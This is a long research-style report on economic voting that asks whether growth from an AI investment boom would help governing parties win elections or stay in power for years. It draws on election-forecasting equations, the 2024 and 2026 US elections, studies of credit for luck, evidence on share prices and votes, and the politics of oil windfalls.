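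Psychologists had already found the same habit in medical patients. In an article for YouGov, Lenz described a study in which patients judged how painful a colonoscopy had been by its worst moment and its end, not by the whole experience. Participants in an experiment have no stake in a fictional economy, so their answers alone would not prove much about real elections. But the answers fit the election results, and a simple change in presentation removed the bias, which is hard to explain if people had deliberately chosen to ignore the early years.

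Some researchers doubt that voters are so forgetful. Christopher Wlezien has found evidence that they take in economic news more continuously through the term. Hibbs's weights imply that memories fade gradually, and Fair counts inflation and strong quarters over almost the whole term. With so few presidential elections to study, it is difficult to tell which pattern is right. Voters may also remember rising prices for longer than they remember growth.

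Politicians act as if voters have short memories. In 1971 and 1972, President Nixon pressed the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Arthur Burns, to stimulate the economy before the election. Nixon won in a landslide, and high inflation followed. A president would find it harder to time a boom in AI investment to an election than to press for stimulus.

### Other democracies

Lewis-Beck and Stegmaier found economic voting across the world's democracies, but the size of the effect varies widely between countries and between elections in the same country. In *The Economic Vote*, Duch and Stevenson analyzed 165 election surveys from 19 countries over two decades. For each survey, they estimated how voters' views of the economy affected their choice of party, then calculated how much support a government would lose if those views became moderately worse. The party of the president or prime minister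 would typically lose about five percentage points, but in some elections the loss would be close to zero.

Duch and Stevenson (2005) suggest that the variation arises because voters judge the government's competence by the economy, rather than simply punishing it for bad times, as an older view held. On their account, voters ignore the economy when it reveals little about competence, for example because world markets drive most of the ups and downs. This makes growth less reliable help for an incumbent than one might conclude from a single equation for one country.

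*How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?* (Brender and Drazen, 2008) gives reason to doubt that an AI boom would keep a rich country's government in office. Brender and Drazen studied whether leaders or their parties won reelection in 74 countries between 1960 and 2003. Faster growth over the term raised the chance of reelection only in developing countries and new democracies. In developed countries, growth had no reliable effect, though voters rewarded low inflation and punished budget deficits.

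Their result does not necessarily contradict Fair's. They measured growth over a whole term, but voters may respond mainly to the last year. They also recorded only whether the incumbent won, so a government that rises from 44 to 47 percent of the vote and still loses counts as a failure, even though growth may have helped it. Growth rates also differ less among rich countries, which makes any effect harder to detect. But keeping a party's AI policy in place depends on reelection. If ordinary differences in growth rarely change who governs a rich democracy, a boom would have to be unusually large to do so.

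### Midterm elections

American voters choose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate halfway through each presidential term. The president's party has lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterm elections since the Second World War, according to the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, with losses ranging from 4 seats in 1962 to 63 in 2010. The exceptions were 1998, when Republicans were impeaching President Clinton, and 2002, after the September 11 attacks. The economy was also booming in 1998, so it's hard to tell how much voters were rewarding prosperity and how much they were reacting to the impeachment.

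Political scientists have several explanations for why the president's party usually does worse in midterms. The president's less committed supporters often stay home when the president is not on the ballot, while opponents have a reason to turn out. Some voters also want Congress to restrain the president. Fair found signs of this when he estimated separate equations for presidential elections, House elections in presidential years, and midterms. The larger a party's share of the presidential vote, the worse it did in the next midterm.

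In *Presidential and Congressional Vote-share Equations*, Fair used data from 1916 to 2006 and found strong evidence that the economy affects both presidential and House elections, although the effects on House elections are smaller. In *Midterms are a backlash, not a referendum*, Morris (2026) found no correlation between the change in GDP and the number of seats won or lost at midterms. He considers which party holds the White House the best predictor of midterm results, and thinks that consumer sentiment and presidential approval capture whatever influence the economy has better than growth or share prices do.

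Fair and Morris disagree partly because they use different methods. Fair looks at vote shares and controls for other influences, whereas Morris compares growth directly with seats. Seats are a noisy measure of support because a party that holds few marginal districts cannot lose many seats. In 2022, real household incomes fell sharply as prices rose and pandemic aid ended, yet the Democrats lost only nine House seats. In a sample of 20 elections, one such outlier can considerably change the apparent relationship between growth and seats.

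Both would agree that growth does little to protect the party in office. Brookings' *What history tells us about the 2026 midterm elections* reports swings of 4.3 to 17.4 points in the national House vote at midterms since 2000. Even if an extra point of growth had as much effect as in a presidential election, it would shift the gap between the parties by less than 1.4 points.

Forecasters therefore expect a loss and estimate its size. *Consistency of Forecasts for the U.S. House of Representatives* (2018) describes a model that predicts the change in seats from real disposable income growth in the first half of the year, the president's approval rating in June, and whether the election is a midterm. Tien and Lewis-Beck (2026), in *Political Economy Forecasts*, treat midterms as referendums on the president's party. They combined approval, income growth and the stage of the presidency with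 local conditions and other factors, and expected the Republicans to lose between 17 and 33 House seats in 2026. *Democrats are still likely to flip the House, but it's close* describes a model that projected a Democratic gain of 46 seats when its economic measure had grown by just 0.4 percent in a year, but warns that this result was far out of line with other forecasts.

These models all predicted Republican losses, but of different sizes. *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026) reported that all 12 House forecasts in a special issue of a political science journal favored the Democrats. A strong economy might have saved some Republican seats, but almost nobody who studies midterms expected it to produce a Republican gain.

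### Has the link weakened?

Many American voters no longer seem to be swayed by the economy. Roughly 60 percent are partisans, and about nine in ten of those consistently vote for their party's candidates. Growth is therefore unlikely to change how more than half of the electorate votes, so any gain for the party in office has to come mainly from the rest. This helps explain why landslides are rare in modern presidential elections.

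Party loyalty also changes how people see the economy. After a change of president, the winner's supporters quickly become more cheerful about the economy and the loser's supporters more gloomy, long before any new policy could have affected it. This makes surveys of economic voting, including those that Budi pooled, harder to interpret. If someone thinks the economy is good and votes for the incumbent, the opinion may have caused the vote, or loyalty to the party may have caused both.

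The New Republic's *Maybe It's Not the Economy, Stupid?* argues that the link between the economy and support for the party in office has weakened. It quotes the political scientist Joseph Ura, who suggests that people increasingly default to their party and adjust their views on the issues to match. It also cites the misery index, the sum of the unemployment and inflation rates. The index was relatively low under President Trump before the pandemic, but his approval ratings were middling at best. Under President Biden, it fell from 12.6 in June 2022 to 6.7 in August 2024, but voters still trusted Trump more on the economy and inflation.

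Surveys that interview the same people repeatedly can help separate views of the economy from party loyalty. Michael Lewis-Beck, Richard Nadeau and Angelo Elias used such surveys in 2008 and found that views of the economy still substantially affected how people voted after accounting for their earlier party loyalties. The data predate much of the recent polarization, so the effect may have shrunk since.

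Party loyalty affects how voters judge the economy, but it does not fully determine their views. RealClearPolling's *Even Republicans Think the Economy Is Getting Worse* cites a poll in which only 39 percent of people who voted for Trump in 2024 called the economy excellent or good, while 60 percent called it fair or poor. Among all voters, 21 percent called it excellent or good.

Public opinion has clearly diverged from economic growth. Rattner reported in October 2026 that consumer sentiment stood at 48, the lowest in the survey's history and 51 points below October 2018. Economic growth was only about a percentage point lower than it had been then. He attributes much of the gloom to inflation driven by tariffs and the Iran war. This could mean either that people have stopped responding to the economy or that they are responding more to prices than to growth.

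### The 2024 election

The Democrats lost the 2024 presidential election even though the US economy grew by 2.8 percent that year, unemployment was a little over 4 percent, and inflation was far below its mid-2022 peak of 9 percent. In February, Fortune's *Biden will win reelection unless these 4 things happen in the economy* (2024) reported that a model from the research firm Moody's Analytics pointed to a Biden victory if the economy kept improving. Mark Zandi, the firm's chief economist, said the change in the economy mattered at least as much as its level. The economy did keep improving, but Biden withdrew in July, and Vice President Kamala Harris lost to Trump.

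Fair's equation nevertheless came very close, with a final prediction on October 30 of 49.5 percent of the two-party vote for the Democrats, who received 49.3. Fairly good growth helped them, but high inflation canceled the benefit. Fair concluded that the Democrats would probably have won if inflation had been much lower. Using the 2018 coefficients, the prediction would have been about 1.4 points higher, or 50.9 percent, if inflation had averaged two points a year less.

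The misery index didn't capture this because it includes only the past year's inflation, while Fair averages inflation over nearly the whole term. By the fall of 2024, consumer prices had stopped rising quickly but were still about 20 percent higher than when Biden took office, so shoppers who remembered the old prices had no reason to feel that the problem was over.

This explanation was not invented after the defeat, since inflation had been in the equation for decades. Fair's first prediction for 2024, which he made in November 2022 from his own economic forecasts, was 48.2 percent. Lockerbie's *The Challenge of Forecasting the 2024 Presidential and House Elections* also predicted a narrow defeat for the president's party, using voters' pessimism about the economy rather than economic statistics. But it predicted that the party would lose 12 House seats, and the Democrats gained slightly.

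Fair's equation missed the 2024 result by only 0.2 points, which was partly luck, since its standard error is 3 points. *A Simple Presidential Election Model, Using Three Economic Variables* (2024), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, calculated before the election that the equation had underestimated the Democrats in eight of the previous ten contests, by 1.8 points on average. In Trump's two earlier campaigns, the average error was 4.4 points. If the equation had underestimated the Democrats by that much again, Harris would have won almost 54 percent of the two-party vote. Judged by Fair's equation, 2024 was therefore an ordinary election, while 2016 and 2020 need a special explanation.

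Evidence from other countries supports the view that prices strongly influence votes. Long before the pandemic, Brender and Drazen found that voters in developed countries rewarded low inflation. In 2024 the governing parties of Britain and Japan, both on the right, also lost heavily after a period of high inflation. Each had other troubles, but American polarization cannot explain their defeats.

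The size of the inflation effect remains uncertain. Prices rose slowly in the United States for most of the three decades before 2021, so Fair's estimate of the effect relies heavily on older elections, when voters were less partisan. Income measures do not resolve the uncertainty, because relief payments briefly raised disposable income in early 2021 and make the rest of Biden's term look worse by comparison. The replies to the skeptics show that the 2024 election does not refute economic voting, but one close election cannot show that the link between the economy and the vote is as strong as it was in 1980.

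An AI boom's effect on the vote for the president's party could depend more on the balance between growth and inflation than on the size of either. Using Fair's 2018 coefficients, a boom that added one percentage point to election-year growth and one point a year to inflation throughout the term would leave the party very slightly worse off, unless it also produced more quarters of strong growth.

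## Would voters give the government credit for AI-driven growth?

In Fair's and Hibbs's equations, a point of growth helps the party in office by the same amount whatever caused it. Voters may give the government less credit for the AI boom, because a handful of private companies and a world market for chips are producing it, and voters could reasonably conclude that no politician deserves thanks. But studies of credit and blame suggest that voters often reward leaders for good luck, although less so in established democracies with educated voters. The kind of growth may matter more than its cause. A president is likely to gain most if AI raises wages broadly, gain a little if it mainly raises share prices, and gain nothing or lose support if people can see it destroying jobs.

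### Whom voters hold responsible

In the early 1990s, political scientists could show that the economy affected votes within many countries, but comparisons between countries gave weak and inconsistent results. *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* (Powell and Whitten 1993) attributed this to differences in clarity of responsibility, meaning how easily voters can tell whom to reward or punish. This is easier when one disciplined party holds a majority and governs alone than when parties share power or the opposition controls a second chamber. The paper found that voters held governing parties responsible for the economy only where responsibility was clear.

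Clarity of responsibility can also change within a country. *A cross-national analysis of economic voting*, a later study by researchers at the universities of Montreal and Rochester, measures it with an index that combines lasting institutions with shorter-term conditions. In the United States, Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2025 and 2026, so voters had little doubt about who was governing. From January 2027 the Democrats will control Congress, and each party will be able to claim credit for growth and blame the other for high prices. By this theory, the economy should affect votes somewhat less in 2028 than it would have under one-party control.

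Powell and Whitten focused on how politicians share power. With AI, voters may also doubt that any politician is responsible. In *Economic Geography and Economic Voting*, Ebeid and Rodden reasoned, much as Duch and Stevenson did, that voters learn little about a US governor from growth that depends on the weather, commodity prices or federal policy. *Ebeid and Rodden economic geography and economic voting*, a summary of their study, contrasts the governor of a farming state, who can do little to raise incomes, with the governor of an industrial state, who can court investors and promote local companies. Voters seemed to understand the difference, since the economy had less influence on governors' elections in states that depended on farming and natural resources.

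If voters thought about AI in the same way, they would give a president little credit for investments that a few companies chose to make. The Trump administration has a better claim to credit for the boom than a governor has for good rainfall, because it issued executive orders to speed up data center construction. But whether people accept that claim will depend partly on their party. In *Are Governors Responsible for the State Economy?*, Adam Brown found that voters assign responsibility for the economy along party lines, so Republicans are likely to credit the president with the AI boom and Democrats the companies.

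### Rewarding leaders for luck

Oil prices offer a cleaner test of whether voters reward luck, because no governor can control them. Wolfers (2002), in *Are Voters Rational?*, found that voters in oil-producing states tended to re-elect their governors when oil prices rose and to remove them when prices fell. Leigh and Wolfers (2002), in *Oil prices may make US voters swing*, looked at every governor's race since the Second World War and described the reverse pattern in manufacturing states, where expensive oil brought on recessions and voters threw out the incumbents.

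These voters judged governors by comparing their state's economy with the nation's, and Leigh and Wolfers found no general tendency to punish governors for a national downturn. But this rule of thumb fails in states whose economies swing more than the national one. Suppose a state always grows one and a half times as fast as the country. When national growth rises from 2 to 4 percent, the state's growth rises from 3 to 6 percent, and its lead doubles from one percentage point to two. The governor looks better by comparison but did nothing to cause the change. Wolfers found that voters in such states consistently re-elected incumbents during national booms and voted them out in recessions.

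Wolfers calls these voters "quasi-rational." He and Leigh attribute the mistake to the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining a result by the people involved and overlooking their circumstances. Company boards make the same mistake when they pay chief executives for good luck. If the pattern holds for AI, the governor of a state full of data centers or AI companies would gain support from the boom even if they had done nothing to attract them.

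The study also gives a reason to doubt Ebeid and Rodden's more flattering view of voters, since oil states are exactly where people should have learned to ignore the economy. Both findings can be true, because voters in those states may give the economy less weight than voters elsewhere do, but still more than they should when judging governors.

*Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that even fully rational voters should respond to events no politician caused, because such events change what voters can learn about their leaders. A flood, for example, reveals whether the government prepared for floods. An AI boom might reveal whether a government can build power lines fast enough to keep electricity affordable. On this view, a boom would help a government that handled it well and could hurt one that handled it badly. If voters instead mistakenly credit the government for growth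 it didn't cause, the government gains however it handles the boom.

### Luck in national elections

Voters can judge a president by comparing the country's economy with those of other countries. In *Benchmarking across borders* (2012), Kayser and Peress found that growth relative to other countries had up to twice as much effect on the vote as national growth alone. The part of growth that a country shared with the rest of the world had much less effect. Few voters look up foreign statistics, and Kayser and Peress concluded that journalists make the comparison for them when they describe the economy as strong or weak. An AI boom concentrated in the United States would therefore help the president's party more than one that raised growth equally everywhere, which would help few governments.

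A country can also outgrow its neighbors by luck. Hayes, Imai and Shelton, in *Attribution Error in Economic Voting*, give the example of an American slowdown that hurts Brazil, which trades heavily with the United States, but not Uruguay. Uruguay's voters might then reward their government for escaping the slump, even though it did nothing to prevent it.

To measure such mistakes, Hayes and colleagues studied changes of government in 72 democracies from 1990 to 2009. They predicted each country's growth from the growth of the countries that buy its exports, giving more weight to bigger customers. A government has little influence over those economies, so they treated the predicted part of growth as luck. When such bad luck lowered growth by one percentage point, the chance that the country would change its president or prime minister, which averaged 58 percent, rose by 8.2 percentage points.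 On average, voters did not distinguish between growth from abroad and growth produced at home.

But the response to luck was significantly weaker in countries with freer media, longer experience of democracy or better-educated voters, and it largely disappeared in the countries that ranked highest on these measures. The United States has long experience of democracy and an educated electorate, so its voters may be better than most at discounting growth that the government did not cause. If good luck has as large an effect as bad luck, the average estimate implies that the 0.3 percentage points a year AI seems to be adding to US growth would lower the chance of a change of president by about 2.5 percentage points. The true effect in the United States is probably smaller, but it may not be zero, because the voters who rewarded governors for oil prices were also American.

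The same research suggests that the AI boom could help governments outside the United States. Factories in Taiwan make much of the hardware for American data centers, so its economy benefits from spending that its government did not bring about. Taiwan is also a younger democracy, and the study found that voters in younger democracies were more likely to reward such luck.

### When the gains go to the top

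Most of the AI boom's stock market gains have gone to a small share of households. Research on past growth suggests that other voters still give the government credit for growth that passes them by. *The News Media and the Politics of Inequality in Advanced Democracies* (2023) describes a study of US presidential elections from 1952 to 2012 in which Larry Bartels found what he called class-biased economic voting. For a given rate of average income growth, the incumbent party did better when more of the growth went to families at the 95th percentile of income. Voters in the poorest third of the population responded to income growth at the top but not to average growth. Middle-income voters responded to both, but about twice as strongly to growth at the top.

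Bartels had only 16 elections, too few to separate two kinds of income growth with much confidence. Timothy Hicks, Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews (2016) therefore looked for the same pattern elsewhere. In surveys from Sweden and Britain, they found that, for a given rate of average growth, lower- and middle-income voters backed the incumbent party more when the incomes of the richest 5 percent grew faster. Those voters seemed unmoved by income growth among the other 95 percent. Across 200 postwar elections in 15 rich countries, governing parties also gained votes when the richest 5 percent took a larger share of income.

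It seems odd that poorer voters would reward a government for enriching other people. They may do so because they learn about the national economy from the news, which tracks how the rich are doing. *Whose News?* (Jacobs, Matthews and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in American newspapers. Later research extended the test to about two million articles published between 1977 and 2014 in 32 newspapers from 16 countries. Economic coverage became more positive when incomes grew among the richest fifth of the population. Income growth in each of the other four fifths, tested separately, had no detectable relationship with the tone of the news.

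Newspaper owners' interests may play a part, but the bias was similar in left-wing and right-wing papers. The researchers think much of the bias arises because journalists report on GDP, unemployment and company values, which in recent decades have usually improved when top incomes rose. When they controlled for these three measures, the link between cheerful news and the income share of the richest 1 percent shrank by almost two-thirds.

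An AI boom that raises GDP and share prices should therefore produce good economic news, regardless of who gets the money. That could help an incumbent, but consumers' gloom during the present boom suggests that good news about companies does not make up for high prices. The newspaper data also end in 2014, and many people now get their news elsewhere.

### Share prices and votes

Testing whether a rising stock market wins votes is difficult, because share prices may rise when investors expect a certain party to win. Crane, Koch and Lin (2024), in *Real Effects of Markets on Politics*, got around this by comparing counties. If a rising market wins votes, it should win more where more people own shares. They measured share ownership by the proportion of residents' income that came from dividends, and combined this with stock returns over the four years before each presidential election from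 1992 to 2020. When the market had done well, counties with more shareholders were more likely than others to vote for the incumbent party. The effect remained after controlling for economic growth, wages and unemployment.

To show the size of the stock market's effect on voting, Koch and Lin estimated how the 2008 election might have gone if the market had done as well beforehand as it did from 1997 to 2000. John McCain, the candidate of the incumbent Republicans, might have won 242 more counties and five more states, including Florida and Ohio. Those states would have given him 86 more electoral votes, for a total of 259, but he needed 270 to win. The AI boom's effect should be smaller, because this comparison replaces a historic crash with a historic boom, while without the AI boom the market would probably have had a few ordinary years.

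The method shows that places with many shareholders respond more than places with few, but it cannot show whether people without shares are pleased, indifferent or resentful when the market rises, which matters for AI-driven growth.

Evidence on presidents' approval ratings is harder to interpret. In a blog post published by LSE (2013), researchers argued that share prices should affect approval because more than half of US households own stock, directly or through retirement plans and mutual funds. The Conversation's *Why US presidents shouldn't rely on stock market performance to win votes*, however, reported a strong negative correlation between share prices and approval over 20 years. Under President Obama, for example, the market rose sharply while his approval slowly declined. But presidents usually become less popular the longer they serve, and share prices usually rise over time,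 so the two would tend to move in opposite directions even if a rising market helped presidents. The comparison between counties avoids this problem and is better evidence.

### Robots, computers and local jobs

Earlier research on technology and voting mostly concerns people harmed by technological change. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found that places in Western Europe more exposed to industrial robots moved toward the nationalist and radical right. Frey, Berger and Chen found that American districts more exposed to robots swung toward Donald Trump in 2016, when the Democrats held the White House. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll studied ordinary British workers who gained from digitalization, typically fairly educated people whose pay rose as their industries adopted computers. These workers became more likely to support the party in office, and also more likely to support the Conservatives.

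Credit is hard to measure because growth can move votes toward one party for reasons unrelated to who is in office. Fedaseyeu, Gilje and Strahan (2015), in *Voter Preferences and Political Change*, found that local shale booms won votes for Republican candidates and made people more supportive of conservative interests. A Democrat in office during such a boom could therefore lose because of the growth.

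Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, provide the most direct evidence on AI so far. They compared how 2,715 US counties voted in the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT. To measure each county's exposure to AI, they used a large database of job advertisements and counted those that asked for AI skills. Their measure is:

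AI exposure = the sum, over all occupations, of (rise in AI's share of the occupation's vacancies × the occupation's share of local jobs in about 2009)

If software developers held 2 percent of a county's jobs in 2009, and the share of developer vacancies asking for AI skills rose by 5 percentage points, developers would add 0.1 points to the county's exposure. The weights are based on 2009 employment so that people who moved to the county during the AI boom don't distort them.

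An increase of 0.1 points, which is one standard deviation, raised the Democratic share of the vote by 3.4 percentage points and the chance of the county flipping to the Democrats by 6.4 points. The gain was about 5 points in Republican strongholds and about 2 in Democratic ones. The researchers found no comparable effect when they repeated the analysis for 2016 to 2020, before companies had widely adopted AI.

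They think two things were happening. In Republican areas, some voters rewarded President Biden's party for a stronger local job market. Surveys support this: moderates and independents in more exposed places reported less unemployment, thought better of the economy and approved more of Biden. In Democratic areas, the share of university-educated residents rose, and such residents are more likely to vote for Democrats anyway, so this second effect isn't credit for growth.

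The size of the effect is a reason to doubt that AI jobs caused it. An exposure of 0.1 points is about one extra AI vacancy in every thousand, or ten in a county with 10,000 vacancies. So few jobs could hardly move 3.4 percent of the vote by themselves. AI vacancies may instead reflect broader features of a county, such as a prosperous economy that attracts many kinds of skilled work. Antoniades and colleagues controlled for education, earlier trade and robot shocks, Covid-19 and much else, but their exposure measure uses each county's own vacancies, so a local upswing could raise both the measure and the incumbent's vote. Studies of this type more often use national trends to avoid this problem.

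A comparison of counties also cannot show how AI affected the national vote. The Democrats lost in 2024, and they could have done better in counties with AI jobs without gaining votes nationally. They were both the incumbents and the party that educated workers prefer, so they benefited from moderates who were pleased with the local economy and from graduates who moved in for the new jobs. Under a Republican president, these two effects would oppose each other, because the moderates might vote Republican while the graduates would mostly vote Democratic.

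### Job losses and blame

It is less clear whom voters would blame if AI took their jobs. In several recent experiments, some workers felt less secure when researchers told them about AI's effects on employment. Antoniades and colleagues are skeptical, because many of these experiments ask people to imagine losing their jobs to AI, and the wording can strongly influence the answers. In studies of real workers, they tended to blame trade and immigration more than machines for their insecurity. Andrew Yang built his 2020 presidential campaign on the threat of automation and attracted little support.

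Most of that evidence predates AI systems that can do a day's office work unaided, and opinions have started to shift. Using a Gallup survey of workers, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in *The Politics of AI* that Democrats used AI more often at work than Republicans, largely because of differences in education and occupation. Through 2025, supporters of the two parties saw a similar risk of losing their jobs to AI, but by the first quarter of 2026 there was a gap of 4.2 percentage points. If the gap keeps growing, voters may come to judge AI's effect on jobs as they already judge the wider economy, partly by whether their own party is in power.

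In an interview with ChinaTalk, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued that even a small number of job losses could become a major political issue. Politicians in both parties have reasons to publicize any layoffs that companies blame on AI. Leicht imagines a single event in which AI appears to eliminate 20,000 jobs. That would be less than 2 percent of the layoffs US employers make in an ordinary month, but it would be much more newsworthy than the rest.

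It also matters which workers lose out. Leicht thinks AI particularly threatens junior office jobs, and that more people would sympathize with a graduate who cannot start a career than with an older steelworker who has lost one. Many voters have children who hope for office careers. Leicht's view is a forecast, but sociotropic voters could respond to such losses even if their own jobs were safe.

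Antoniades and colleagues' research suggests that voters may blame foreigners for jobs lost to software, as they have for jobs lost to robots, which could help an incumbent escape blame. Escaping blame would be harder for a president who had publicly taken credit for the AI boom, because persuading voters that the government is responsible for the growth will also make it seem more responsible for the layoffs.

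### Three kinds of growth

The electoral effect of AI-driven growth is therefore likely to depend on how people experience it.

| Kind of growth | Likely effect on the party in office | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wages rise broadly | A clear gain, close to the usual reward for growth | Fairly high |
| Share prices rise but hiring is flat | A small gain, mostly where many people own shares | Moderate |
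| GDP rises but people see AI taking jobs | No gain, and probably a loss | Low |

Broad wage growth would help an incumbent most because people would see the gain in their own pay and hear about it in the news, and moderate voters would not need to understand where it came from. High inflation could eliminate the electoral reward. Doubts about whether the government deserved the credit might reduce it in a country like the United States, but the studies of governors suggest they would not eliminate it.

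The AI boom so far most closely resembles rising share prices with flat hiring. Class-biased economic voting may still favor the incumbent, since the gains go to the top and the business news is good. But if AI raises share prices without creating many jobs, the reward should be smaller than past elections imply. In many of the countries studied, including the United States, top incomes have tended to grow faster when unemployment was falling, so voters who appeared to reward gains for the rich were often living through a good job market too.

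Growth with visible job losses has the least precedent. The study of newspapers in 16 countries found that rising unemployment made news coverage more negative even after accounting for GDP growth and share prices, so rapid growth would not guarantee good headlines. A government could try to limit the anger by compensating people who lose their jobs. Leicht says this worked reasonably well for steelworkers near the end of their careers, who could retire early on a decent income. Early retirement is not an option for a 22-year-old who cannot find a first job.

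## Could an AI boom keep one party in power for many years?

If the AI boom affects voters as past growth has, it is unlikely to keep one party in power for long in an established democracy. Governing parties lose about two percentage points of the vote per term on average, roughly ten times what the boom seems to add. Oil money, the closest comparison researchers have tested, has kept leaders in office in autocracies but not in democracies. This evidence would be a much weaker guide if AI produced growth far beyond past experience, or if governments came to depend on AI profits for their revenue.

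### Winning once and winning repeatedly

An AI boom could keep one party in power for many years only if it helped that party win repeatedly. Growth would have to stay high through several election years, because voters respond mainly to recent growth. Voters would also have to keep crediting the same party for the boom, even when its opponents control Congress. And the opposition would have to be unable or unwilling to adopt the same economic policy, or voters could change the government without risking the boom.

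A small advantage in each election would not keep a party in power much longer. Suppose that every presidential race would be tied without the boom, and that AI adds one percentage point to growth in each election year. By Fair's equation, the party in office would have a 59 percent chance of winning each race instead of 50 percent. Its chance of winning four in a row would rise from 6 percent to 12 percent, and on average it would stay in office a little under two years longer. If the boom were the size Furman estimates, the party would gain less than half a year.

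### The cost of ruling

Those figures are generous, because they assume that voters never tire of the party in power. In *The Cost of Ruling*, Nannestad and Paldam (1999) compared the governing parties' vote at 282 elections in 19 developed democracies, from 1948 to 1997, with their vote at the previous election. Governments that served a normal term lost about 2.25 percentage points on average. They point out that this is odd, because an average government performs as well as a sensible voter should have expected.

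The country averages ranged from a gain of 0.7 points in Germany to a loss of 5.4 in Luxembourg, and the United States averaged a loss of 2.5. But the differences between countries were no larger than chance would produce. Individual elections varied much more. In parliamentary systems the standard deviation was 4.5 points, so about three governments in ten would gain votes. The average loss grew from around 2 points until the late 1980s to around 5 in the 1990s.

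A party would need more than three extra percentage points of growth in every election year to make up a loss of 2.25 points of vote share, according to Fair's estimate for the United States. Furman's simulation implies that AI has added less than a tenth of that much growth.

Nannestad and Paldam think the most likely cause is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. On this view, a government loses more support among the people it has hurt than it gains among the people it has helped. If they are right, an AI boom that produced both winners and losers could reduce the government's vote even if the winners gained more than the losers lost.

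Other researchers accept the average but dispute that the decline is gradual. Cuzán and Heggen (2025), in *A cruise-and-crash model of the cost of ruling*, studied national and state or provincial elections in Australia, Canada, Germany and the United States. Governing parties kept roughly the same share of the vote from one victory to the next, and nearly all of their losses came in the election that removed them. The size of that final loss did not depend on how long they had governed. In US governors' races it averaged 12 points, according to *The Cost of Ruling* (2022).

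Part of this pattern comes from how the elections are sorted. A party still in office has, by definition, not yet had its worst election, so its record looks steady. Even so, the finding is a useful warning that a string of victories doesn't prove a party is entrenched. A party can look secure until a defeat that no plausible boost from growth would have prevented.

### What oil money did for politicians

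Oil and AI can both give politicians in office an advantage by bringing in a great deal of money that owes little to their skill. Researchers have studied oil's political effects for decades, and some of the best evidence comes from Brazil, where a 1997 law and rising oil prices gave certain coastal towns a windfall. Royalty payments to municipalities rose 27-fold between 1997 and 2008, after adjusting for inflation.

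*Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?* (Monteiro and Ferraz, 2011) uses this as a natural experiment. A town's share depended mainly on whether it lay opposite an offshore oil field, based on lines the national statistics bureau drew from nautical charts. Mayors could not influence where companies drilled. The oil also did not change private employment or the number of local firms, so any effect on votes had to come through the town's budget.

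In the 2000 election, a one-standard-deviation increase in royalties raised a mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points, or about a third. In 2004 and 2008, higher royalties gave mayors no advantage, even though the money kept growing. Mayors had spent much of it on hiring. Monteiro and Ferraz found large increases in the number of municipal employees but no significant improvement in education or health services.

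They argue that voters did not at first know how much money had arrived, and took the new public jobs as a sign of a capable mayor. Once voters learned about the royalties, they expected more for the money. The evidence for what voters knew is indirect but consistent with this explanation. National newspapers wrote more about the royalties over time, and by 2008 mayors in oil towns with local media found it harder to win re-election. An AI windfall for the US government would be front-page news from the start, so a president might not get even the one easy victory that the Brazilian mayors had.

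National leaders show a similar contrast. In *Oil and Political Survival*, Andersen and Aslaksen (2013) measured how long the chief executive's party stayed in power in up to 152 countries. In their main sample, covering 1975 to 2006, an increase in oil production worth 14 percent of GDP was associated with about ten extra months in office, on top of an average of roughly five years. In the least democratic countries, the gain was 14 to 26 months. In democracies, they found no reliable effect. They could have detected one with their method, since they did find that parties last longer when they control every house of the legislature.

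An increase in oil worth 14 percent of GDP is more than five times the size of the whole AI buildout. If an increase that large does not keep a party in power in a democracy, building more data centers probably won't either.

### Why democracies differ

Oil money helps autocrats because they control it and can spend it on staying in power. Andersen and Aslaksen describe an older theory that governments rich in oil tax their people lightly and spend freely, which weakens people's demand for a say in government. Such governments can also use the money to stop independent groups from forming. Mining income, by contrast, tended to shorten leaders' time in office in undemocratic countries, perhaps because rebels and rivals can seize ore and gems more easily than an offshore oil field. AI resembles oil in this respect because it requires enormous investment, and much of the income goes to a few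 large companies that a government can easily tax.

Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, model a ruler who receives resource income and decides how much of it to spend on "self-preservation," which can range from buying votes to violent repression. When the income is small, holding on to office is not worth the expense, and the ruler accepts fair competition. Above a certain threshold, it is worth the expense, and more income leads to more repression, though each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

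To test the model, they followed 131 countries from 1962 to 2009 and treated changes in the world price of each country's main export as windfalls. They measured political systems on a scale from −10 (extreme autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Windfalls had no effect in democracies. A 10 percent price rise eventually lowered the score by 1.65 points in a weak autocracy (−2) and by 0.8 points in a firmer one (−6).

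This test concerns whether a country stays democratic, not which party governs it, but the two are connected. In a democracy, courts, journalists and opposition parties limit what a government can do with a windfall, and the next government inherits the money. The lack of an effect therefore depends on those limits surviving. Andersen and Aslaksen found a strong effect of oil in countries that were only partly democratic when the party took office, so an AI windfall would be more dangerous in a country whose elections and courts were already weakening.

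### Tax cuts and dividends paid for by AI

Governments receive oil money directly, but most of the AI boom's profits go to private companies and their shareholders. A government would have to collect those profits before it could use them to win votes.

Ordinary taxes do some of this without any new law. Tax revenue rises with profits and share prices, and a government could use it to fund tax cuts before an election. But the opposition can also campaign on what to do with the extra money. In 2000, a stock market boom had helped produce a federal surplus of $236 billion under a Democratic president. The Republican candidate, George W. Bush, campaigned on returning much of it to taxpayers, and he won. The federal government now runs a large deficit, so tax revenue from AI would have to grow a great deal to produce a surplus.

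The other route is for the public to own part of the companies. The government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and in June 2026 President Trump said that it might take stakes in leading AI developers. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a proposal for OpenAI to donate shares to a Public Wealth Fund. Anthropic was not taking part. Chen (2026), in *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households*, reported that officials were considering sharing the proceeds with the public. Trump gave an openly political reason, arguing that people would like AI better if they benefited from its success (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

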